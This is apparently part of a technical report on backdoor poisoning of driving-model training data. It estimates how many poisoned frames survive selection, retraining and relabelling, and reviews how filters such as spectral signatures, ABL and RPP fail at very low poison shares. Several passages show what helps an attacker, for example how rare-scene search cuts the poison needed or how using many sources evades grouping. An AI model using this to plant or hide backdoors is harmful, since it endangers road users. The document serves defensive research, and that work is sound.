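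The chance of selection is the fraction of recorded poisoned frames that reach training with the attacker's label intact. It is the product of the survival rates at each step between storage and training. If thinning keeps one frame in 15, search keeps one in 20 of those, and label checks miss half of what remains, the chance is one in 600. Each rate has to apply to frames that survived the earlier steps, because those frames may differ from the rest.

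Suppose a developer has stored 10 billion frames and draws 10 million at random for training. That keeps one in 1,000, so an attacker would need 250,000 poisoned frames in storage for about 250 to reach training. If the developer instead picks the 10 million with a rare-scene search that keeps one poisoned frame in ten, the attacker would need only 2,500 in storage.

| | Random selection | Rare-scene search |
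|---|---|---|
| Chance of selection for a poisoned frame | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Stored poisoned frames for 250 in training | 250,000 | 2,500 |
| Share of stored frames | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 4 million |
| Length of the poisoned video at 30 frames a second | 2.3 hours | 83 seconds |
| Share of training frames | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Exposures with three uses per frame | 750 | 750 |

The model trains on the same number of poisoned frames in both cases, although their share of the stored recordings differs a hundredfold. The figure of 250 comes from the language-model experiments, and nobody has shown that it is enough for a driving model.

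The calculation also gives only an average. If the developer picks single frames at random, training will usually include between about 220 and 280 poisoned frames. The number varies far more if the developer picks whole clips. The 250,000 poisoned frames would fill about 833 ten-second clips, so keeping one clip in 1,000 would leave 0.83 of a poisoned clip on average. The developer would have a 43% chance of keeping no poisoned clips, a 36% chance of keeping one, with 300 frames, and a 20% chance of keeping two or more. The 300 frames in a clip would all show the same ten seconds of one street.

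### Why the share of raw recordings says little about safety

Under random selection, collecting more clean recordings protects the developer even if a backdoor needs a fixed number of poisoned training frames. If clean recordings double the stored data to 20 billion frames and the training set stays at 10 million, the expected number of poisoned frames in training falls from 250 to 125. The attacker therefore has to poison a fixed share of the recordings to get the same number of poisoned frames into training.

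Rare-scene search can remove this protection. Adding 10 billion frames of ordinary driving could make the poisoned share of stored data tiny, but the developer would still train on as many poisoned frames as before if the search still selects one in every ten of them.

Contradicting frames usually pass through the same search, which limits the attacker's advantage. Suppose the trigger occurs naturally, with the correct label, in one frame in a million. The 10 billion stored frames then include 10,000 contradicting frames. With random selection, the attacker has 250,000 frames in storage, so 96% of the frames that show the trigger carry the attacker's label. With rare-scene search, the attacker has only 2,500 frames in storage. If the search keeps one in ten of both kinds, the training data includes 250 poisoned frames and 1,000 contradicting ones, so only 20% of the frames that show the trigger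 carry the attacker's label. Search therefore reduces the number of poisoned frames needed, but mainly for triggers that hardly ever occur in ordinary driving.

A developer can measure how strongly its own rules favour a type of scene:

enrichment = share of the training set / share of the stored recordings

Random selection gives a ratio of about 1, while rare-scene search in the worked example gives the poisoned frames a ratio of 100. The developer doesn't know which frames are poisoned, but it can calculate the ratio for every type of scene it can recognise. Small groups with high ratios deserve the closest checks, because a few poisoned frames in such a group could make up a much larger share of the training set than of the stored data.

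This requires records that link each training frame to its source, the rule that selected it, its sampling weight and the number of times it was used in training. Developers could also test the selection rules by adding a few hundred harmless, correctly labelled clips of unusual scenes to the stored data, counting how many the software selects, and deleting them before training. They would need to repeat the test whenever the rules changed, because a new search model can alter the chance of selection even when the recordings stay the same.

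### Relabelling and periodic retraining

Developers often relabel old recordings when they have better software. This lowers the number of poisoned frames if the new labels correct the attacker's false ones. The new labels may come from a model such as Alpamayo 2 Super, which NVIDIA offers as a tool for labelling a developer's own clips. If a labelling model had a backdoor, it could put the attacker's label on clean frames that contained the trigger, so frames that would have counteracted the attack would become poisoned. A developer that uses one generation of its model to label data for the next could pass on a backdoor this way, even if it trains each model from scratch. Comparing the labels with those from a model trained on different data should reveal many such errors.

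The effect of retraining depends on which frames the developer uses. The table covers the case where a training set of 10 million frames starts with 250 poisoned ones and the attacker adds no more.

| Next training run | Expected poisoned frames |
|---|---|
| Stored frames double; 10 million drawn at random | 125 |
| Stored frames double; 20 million drawn at random | 250 |
| Stored frames double; search still keeps one poisoned frame in ten | 250 |
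| Old model continues training on new, clean frames only | 0 |

A model trained from scratch doesn't inherit the old model's backdoor, but it can learn the same one again if the poisoned frames are still in storage. A model whose training continues from the old model's weights starts with the backdoor, which may fade with further training. Many developers would mix old recordings into the new data so that the model doesn't lose earlier skills, and that could bring back the poisoned frames.

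If the attacker's object is still on the street, each month's driving adds more poisoned frames to storage, and the count can rise between training runs. Once the object is gone, deleting recordings after a fixed period would eventually remove the poisoned frames, but it would also remove useful rare scenes.

### How quickly later clean training removes a backdoor

In *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (July 2026), Seddik, Souihi and colleagues tested what happens when clean and poisoned training steps alternate. They considered a developer who hands out training steps to 100 outside trainers, some of them malicious. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In a malicious step, 30% of the images in the batch carried a small patch and a false label.

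Two malicious steps in a row were enough to plant the backdoor. After about 27 clean steps, ASR fell below 50%, the researchers' threshold for a working backdoor. But when half of the trainers were malicious, the backdoor kept returning despite the clean training, and ASR was 99.5% at the end of the test.

Seddik and colleagues also modelled this process mathematically. In the version most favourable to the attacker, clean steps don't undo a partly planted backdoor. Their long-run result then simplifies to

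chance that the backdoor works = 1 − q^(π+1)

where q is the fraction of steps that are clean and π is the number of clean steps the backdoor survives. This is simply the chance that at least one of the last π + 1 steps was malicious. With π = 27, the backdoor works about 95% of the time if one step in ten is malicious, 25% if one in 100 is, and 3% if one in 1,000 is.

These percentages don't carry over to fleet data. A malicious step in the study contained a large dose of poison, whereas 250 poisoned frames scattered through 10 million would mostly arrive one at a time, about 40 steps apart with batches of 1,000. The language-model experiments with scattered documents suggest that scattered poison can still build up, which it couldn't do if a driving model forgot each poisoned frame within 27 steps. The figure of 27 comes from one small classifier, one trigger and one training set-up, so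 a carmaker can't use it to decide how long to keep training on clean data.

The finding that continued poisoning restores a fading backdoor is more relevant to fleets. If a developer ends one training cycle with clean data but leaves the poisoned frames in storage, training on them in the next cycle may restore the backdoor.

The researchers stopped the backdoor's return by checking a random 10% of the steps and giving fewer turns to the trainers they caught. This reduced the final ASR to 7.2%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 80%. A carmaker that trains its own models has no outside trainers to penalise, but it could draw fewer frames from vehicles or suppliers whose data fails a check. If the recordings are anonymous, it could do this for suppliers but not for individual cars.

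## Searching a very large dataset for a few hundred poisoned frames

If a few hundred frames are enough to plant a backdoor, a developer has to find them among perhaps a billion others. The simplest method is to check frames at random. The chance that k checks include at least one poisoned frame is

1 − (1 − m/N)^k

When poisoned frames are a small share of the dataset, a 95% chance of finding at least one takes about 3N/m checks of randomly chosen frames, where N is the total number of frames and m is the number poisoned. That is about 3,000 checks if 0.1% of frames are poisoned, but 12 million if 250 in a billion are. At five seconds a frame, 3,000 checks take about four hours and 12 million take more than eight years of full-time work.

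| Training frames (N) | Checks needed at a fixed share of 0.1% | Checks needed at a fixed count of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3,000 | 1,200 |
| 10 million | 3,000 | 120,000 |
| 1 billion | 3,000 | 12 million |

The inspector's work grows with the dataset if a backdoor needs a fixed number of poisoned frames, but stays the same if it needs a fixed share, because the attacker then has to add poisoned frames in proportion.

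Inspectors also have to recognise a poisoned frame when they see it, which is hard with clean-label poison. If they recognise only one poisoned frame in five, they need 60 million checks instead of 12 million. Even with perfect recognition, they would find only about three of the 250 frames in 12 million checks.

Watching clips can be faster. If 250 of the 3.3 million ten-second clips in a billion frames contain poisoned frames, watching 40,000 random clips, which takes 111 hours, gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them. But if all the poisoned frames are in two clips, the inspector would have to watch 78% of the dataset for the same chance.

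In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) assume that nobody will inspect a large open dataset in full, because this is rarely feasible. Developers therefore need software that picks out the most suspicious frames.

### Filters that look for an unusual direction

Some filters use a model's features, the numbers that an inner layer of the network computes for each image. A well-known example comes from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). The developer trains a model on the suspect data and collects the features of every image with a given label. The software then averages them and finds the direction in which the images vary most around that average. Each image j gets a score

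s_j = (h_j − h̄) · v₁

where h_j is the image's features, h̄ is the class average and v₁ is the direction of greatest variation. As *SCRUB-FL* (2026) explains, the trigger gives the poisoned images something in common, so their features line up with one another more than with those of clean images. They should therefore have unusually high scores, and the developer removes the images that do.

This works only if the poison determines v₁. Suppose a fraction ε of the images in a class are poisoned, and the trigger moves their features a distance d in one direction. That adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance in that direction. For that direction to become v₁, the direction of greatest variation, the added variance must exceed the largest ordinary variance in the class, such as that between day and night images. If that ordinary variation has a standard deviation of 1, d must be at least about 10 when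 1% of the class is poisoned, and about 1,000 when one image in a million is. With a weaker trigger, the filter ranks images by an ordinary difference such as brightness.

Activation clustering has a similar weakness. It sorts the features of each class into clusters and looks for a cluster of poisoned images. If very few images are poisoned, the clusters are likely to reflect ordinary differences among the images instead.

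### Filters that watch how fast examples are learned

Other filters use the loss, the error that training is meant to reduce. Abbasi and colleagues note that poisoned examples often have a low loss early in training. Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) records each example's loss over the first few passes through the data, sets aside the examples with the lowest losses, and later trains the model to unlearn them.

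Models tend to learn poisoned images early because the images all share the same simple link between the trigger and one label, but this depends on having enough of them. Wu and colleagues found that the loss on poisoned images fell faster when the share was higher or the trigger stronger. At a share of 0.1%, each poisoned image still strongly affected the model's weights, but there were too few for their combined effect to dominate. In a fleet dataset with one poisoned frame in four million, the model might train on hardly any poisoned frames during the period that the filter monitors.

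Even heavy poisoning doesn't always produce the early drop. With the small patch from the original stop-sign attack, the loss on poisoned images fell more slowly than on clean ones, although the backdoor eventually worked well. Wu and colleagues suspect that the random image changes used to add variety during training disrupted the patch.

### What happened at lower shares

In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, a filter failed abruptly when less of the dataset was poisoned. They used ABL to set aside 500 CIFAR-10 images after a clean-label attack. All 500 were poisoned when the attack had poisoned 10% of the dataset, but none were when it had poisoned 5%, or 2,500 images. The contrast may be unusually sharp because a clean-label attack can only poison images of the target class, which makes up 10% of CIFAR-10, so at the higher share every image in that class carried the trigger.

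Fine-tuning on clean data showed a similar pattern. As the poison share rose, the attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning first rose and then fell sharply, so fine-tuning sometimes worked better against heavy poisoning than against moderate poisoning. Wu and colleagues studied why this happened with the same clean-label attack. At 5% poison, the backdoored model already classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly, so there was little error left to change its weights. At 10%, it classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed it much more. A model trained on a billion frames with 250 poisoned ones would presumably fit its clean data well too, so fine-tuning might leave the backdoor in place, as it did with some object detectors.

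Two other studies found that detectors struggled with low poison shares, even at levels well above those that matter for fleets. In *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image* (2023), the results of ABL, activation clustering and spectral signatures all depended heavily on the share between 1% and 10%. *PiDAn* (2022) tested its own detector on photographs and traffic signs, and at 5% poison the anomaly index was about 2, below the alarm threshold of 3. It also notes that attacks weaken at low shares, with an ASR of 65% on the photographs and 80% on the signs.

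That is less reassuring for a fleet dataset, where poisoned frames can make up a tiny share of the data and still be numerous enough for the attack to work. To test filters under those conditions, researchers would have to keep the same poisoned images and add clean ones.

### Unbalanced data

Driving data contains far more cars than overturned lorries. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, tested how this kind of imbalance affects filters for poisoned images. They kept one CIFAR-10 class large, shrank the other nine, and labelled poisoned images from the small classes as the large class. The table shows the percentage of poisoned images each filter caught when the trigger was a patch.

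| Filter | Balanced | 2:1 | 10:1 | 100:1 | 200:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 93.1% | 55.6% | 35.2% | 29.7% | 0.1% |
| Activation clustering | 97.8% | 56.1% | 50.8% | 39.2% | 0.0% |
| ABL | 86.4% | 23.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| RPP | 98.5% | 96.7% | 96.7% | 100.0% | 83.3% |

Lin and colleagues blame the decline on the filters' reliance on statistics about whole classes or datasets, which the large class dominates. Poisoned images also make up a smaller share of the target class as the imbalance grows, which may contribute. At an overall share of 0.3%, which they use in several tests, balanced CIFAR-10 would have 150 poisoned images, or about 3% of the target class. At an imbalance of 200:1, the dataset shrinks to about 5,200 images, and the 16 poisoned ones would be about 0.3% of the target class.

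RPP, the paper's own filter, tests each image separately. It adds random noise to the image three times and measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change. A trigger tends to hold the prediction steady, so RPP flags images with unusually small changes, using a cut-off set from 100 clean images. The poisoned images don't have to form a visible group, but the model must have already learned the backdoor. At 200:1, RPP caught 72% of poisoned images with a model trained for 20 passes and 84% with one trained for 100.

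False alarms are a bigger obstacle at fleet scale. On the balanced data, RPP wrongly flagged 5.9% of clean images. At that rate, it would flag 59 million clean frames in a billion, along with about 246 of the 250 poisoned ones. A reviewer would need to check about 720,000 flagged frames at random for a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one. That is far fewer than the 12 million needed without RPP, but still a huge job. For one flagged frame in a hundred to be poisoned, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0025%.

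In theory, RPP's settings should have limited false alarms to about 6%, but the rate reached 14.3% at 200:1 in the patch test and over 20% with some other triggers. One possible reason is that the model had trained on the images under inspection but not on the clean images used to set the cut-off.

### When rarity makes poison easier to find

The lowest share of poisoned data in any of these detection tests is 0.01%, and a different kind of filter did very well at that level. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, poisoned about 230 of 2.3 million captioned images and trained CLIP on them, following the attack by Carlini and Terzis. They then measured the distance from each image's features to their 16th-nearest neighbour among the features of a random batch of 2,048 images and their captions.

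A batch that size contains only 0.2 poisoned images on average, so a poisoned image rarely has another one nearby, and its nearest neighbours are clean images some distance away. If 10% of the data is poisoned, the batch contains about 200 poisoned images. These can be one another's neighbours, so the filter has to look beyond the 16th nearest neighbour. This method therefore works better when a smaller share of the data is poisoned, unlike spectral signatures and ABL, which work worse.

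Huang and colleagues measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a poisoned image gets a more suspicious score than a clean one. A refined version of the distance score reached 99.86%, while ABL reached 27.86%, which is worse than guessing. The results were weaker with a vision transformer, especially for clean-label poison. The AUC there was 71.5%, but that backdoor worked only 19% of the time.

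An AUC of 99.86% means that, on average, 0.14% of clean images look more suspicious than a given poisoned one. In a billion frames, that would be 1.4 million clean frames. Huang and colleagues dealt with false alarms by deleting the most isolated 10% of the data and retraining, which cut the patch attack's ASR from 100% to 0% and barely changed clean accuracy. Deleting 1% was enough for that attack.

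The deletions did little harm partly because the dataset came from the web, and its outliers included placeholder images with only the text "this image is no longer available". In driving data, the outliers would include floods, fallen trees and people in unusual clothing. Deleting even 1% of a billion frames would remove 10 million, including many that the developer had searched for.

The amount of computing looks manageable. The filter took about 15 minutes on four processors, so a billion images would take four to five days if the time grew in proportion, not counting model training. It's less clear whether the filter would still work on 250 frames in a billion, since the model has to learn the trigger well enough to separate those frames from the rest.

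### Filters for object detectors

Filters built for object detectors have been tested mainly on everyday photographs, not driving data. AutoDetect, from Liezenga and colleagues, uses a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The network was trained on ordinary photographs, so it should rebuild an artificial patch badly. The filter looks for the small area with the largest error. It needs no backdoored model, and its score for an image doesn't depend on how many others are poisoned. Its AUC was 96.5% on COCO, 97.0% on Pascal VOC and 94.1% on a small set of military and civilian vehicles.

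On COCO, 3.5% of clean images look more suspicious than a typical poisoned one. At that rate, a billion clean images would include 35 million of them. The method also assumes that the trigger looks unlike anything in normal photographs, which isn't true of a traffic cone or a rubbish bin.

*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) describes a method that checks images while the detector is in use. It changes the background and adds other objects, then measures how much the detector's confidence varies. This variation differs between clean and triggered images, including when the backdoor creates false objects or makes real ones vanish. Liezenga and colleagues list AUCs of 92.4% for the method on COCO and 93.9% on Pascal VOC. No published study appears to have tested any of these filters on fleet recordings or at a poison share below 0.01%.

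### Poison from a single source

A few hundred poisoned frames that are a negligible share of the whole dataset may be a large share of the data from one vehicle, place, supplier or labelling team. Suppose a developer has a billion frames, 50,000 from each of 20,000 sources, and 1,000 of each source's frames show stop signs. One source contains 250 stop signs falsely labelled as speed-limit signs. A second model, trained on other data, checks the labels and disagrees with 1% of the correct ones.

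| | Whole dataset | Affected source |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | 1 billion | 50,000 |
| Poisoned frames | 250 | 250 |
| Poison share | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 200 |
| Random checks for a 95% chance | 12 million | 600 |
| Stop-sign frames | 20 million | 1,000 |
| Disagreements expected without poison | 200,000 | 10 |
| Extra disagreements caused by poison | About 250 | About 250 |

The drop from 12 million checks to 600 applies only if the developer knows which source to inspect. Otherwise, checking 600 frames from each of 20,000 sources takes 12 million checks again. Grouping frames by source reduces the number of random checks only if the developer has a reason to start with certain sources, for example because they are new or because the selection rules strongly favour their frames.

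Comparing disagreement rates between sources is far more effective. An extra 250 disagreements are hard to notice among the 200,000 in the whole dataset, but they raise the affected source's count from an expected 10 to about 260. If counts varied only by chance, the highest among the 20,000 sources would be about 25. Real sources differ more than that, because some have worse cameras or harder streets, but 260 should still stand out.

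Grouping can also make the feature-based filters useful again. If the affected source has 1,000 genuine speed-limit signs, the 250 poisoned frames make up 20% of everything with that label. By the earlier calculation, the trigger then has to shift the features by only about 2.5 standard deviations to determine the direction of greatest variation. With 20 million genuine speed-limit signs in the whole dataset, the shift would have to exceed 280 standard deviations.

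Each grouping catches only some attacks. If 250 different cars each film the same roadside object once, the pattern shows up when the developer groups frames by place, but not by vehicle. False labels from one contractor may cover many places and vehicles, so they show up only when the developer groups frames by labelling source. The developer can't group frames by vehicle if the recordings are anonymous, and very small groups give unreliable statistics. An attacker with access to many unrelated sources could avoid detection under all three groupings.

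Developers can also limit a source's influence without finding the poison. Deep partition aggregation (DPA) splits the training data into parts, trains a model on each and has the models vote. If all the data from one source goes into the same part, poison from that source can corrupt only one vote, however many poisoned frames there are. But each model learns from much less data. Lin and colleagues tested DPA on CIFAR-10 with 50 parts and nine false labels, splitting the data without regard to source. It could guarantee the right answer for 56.2% of test images on balanced data and 14.8% at an imbalance of 200:1, which is far too low for driving.

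### Label disagreements on rare objects

A second model can help even when the poison has no common source. If its output differs from 1% of the labels in a billion frames, including all 250 false ones, the developer gets a list of about 10 million frames. The developer would need to check about 120,000 of these at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned frame. If the developer looks only at stop signs, the list shrinks to about 200,000 frames and the number of checks to about 2,400.

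Small, safety-critical classes are therefore a good place to start, but an unpoisoned model also makes the most mistakes on them, so the actual list of flagged frames could be much longer. The second model must not have been trained on the same poisoned frames, or it may reproduce the false labels. Clean-label poison causes no disagreement because its labels are correct.

### From one poisoned frame to the rest

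Finding one poisoned frame makes the others much easier to find. The developer can search for frames from the same source, place or labelling batch, and use image features to rank the dataset by similarity to the suspicious object. This search takes about the same effort however many poisoned frames there are.

Huang and colleagues found a real case while looking through the most isolated images in their web dataset. Several showed similar birthday cakes with an identical caption, and the dataset contained 798 such images, about 0.03% of the total. Nobody appears to have planted them, but they acted like poison. The researchers used the trained model to reconstruct a cake-like pattern, and adding it to other pictures made the model match them to the cake caption 92% of the time. The same method succeeded only 45% of the time with an unrelated caption and 13% with a random starting pattern.

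A similarity search can still miss poisoned frames. Features of a whole frame mostly describe the street, the weather and the traffic, so the search may return more frames of the same junction rather than frames with the same sticker elsewhere. Searching with a crop of the object works better, but only if the developer has guessed the trigger correctly. The results will also include contradicting frames, which the developer should keep.

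The developer may not need to find every poisoned frame. In the language-model experiment, 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor but 100 did not. If a backdoor in a driving model also needs a minimum number of poisoned frames, removing 200 of 250 could be enough to stop it. But the T-shirt attack worked with 20 images, and if the minimum is that low, the remaining 50 frames would be too many. After cleaning the data, the developer would have to retrain the model and test it on new images of the suspected trigger.
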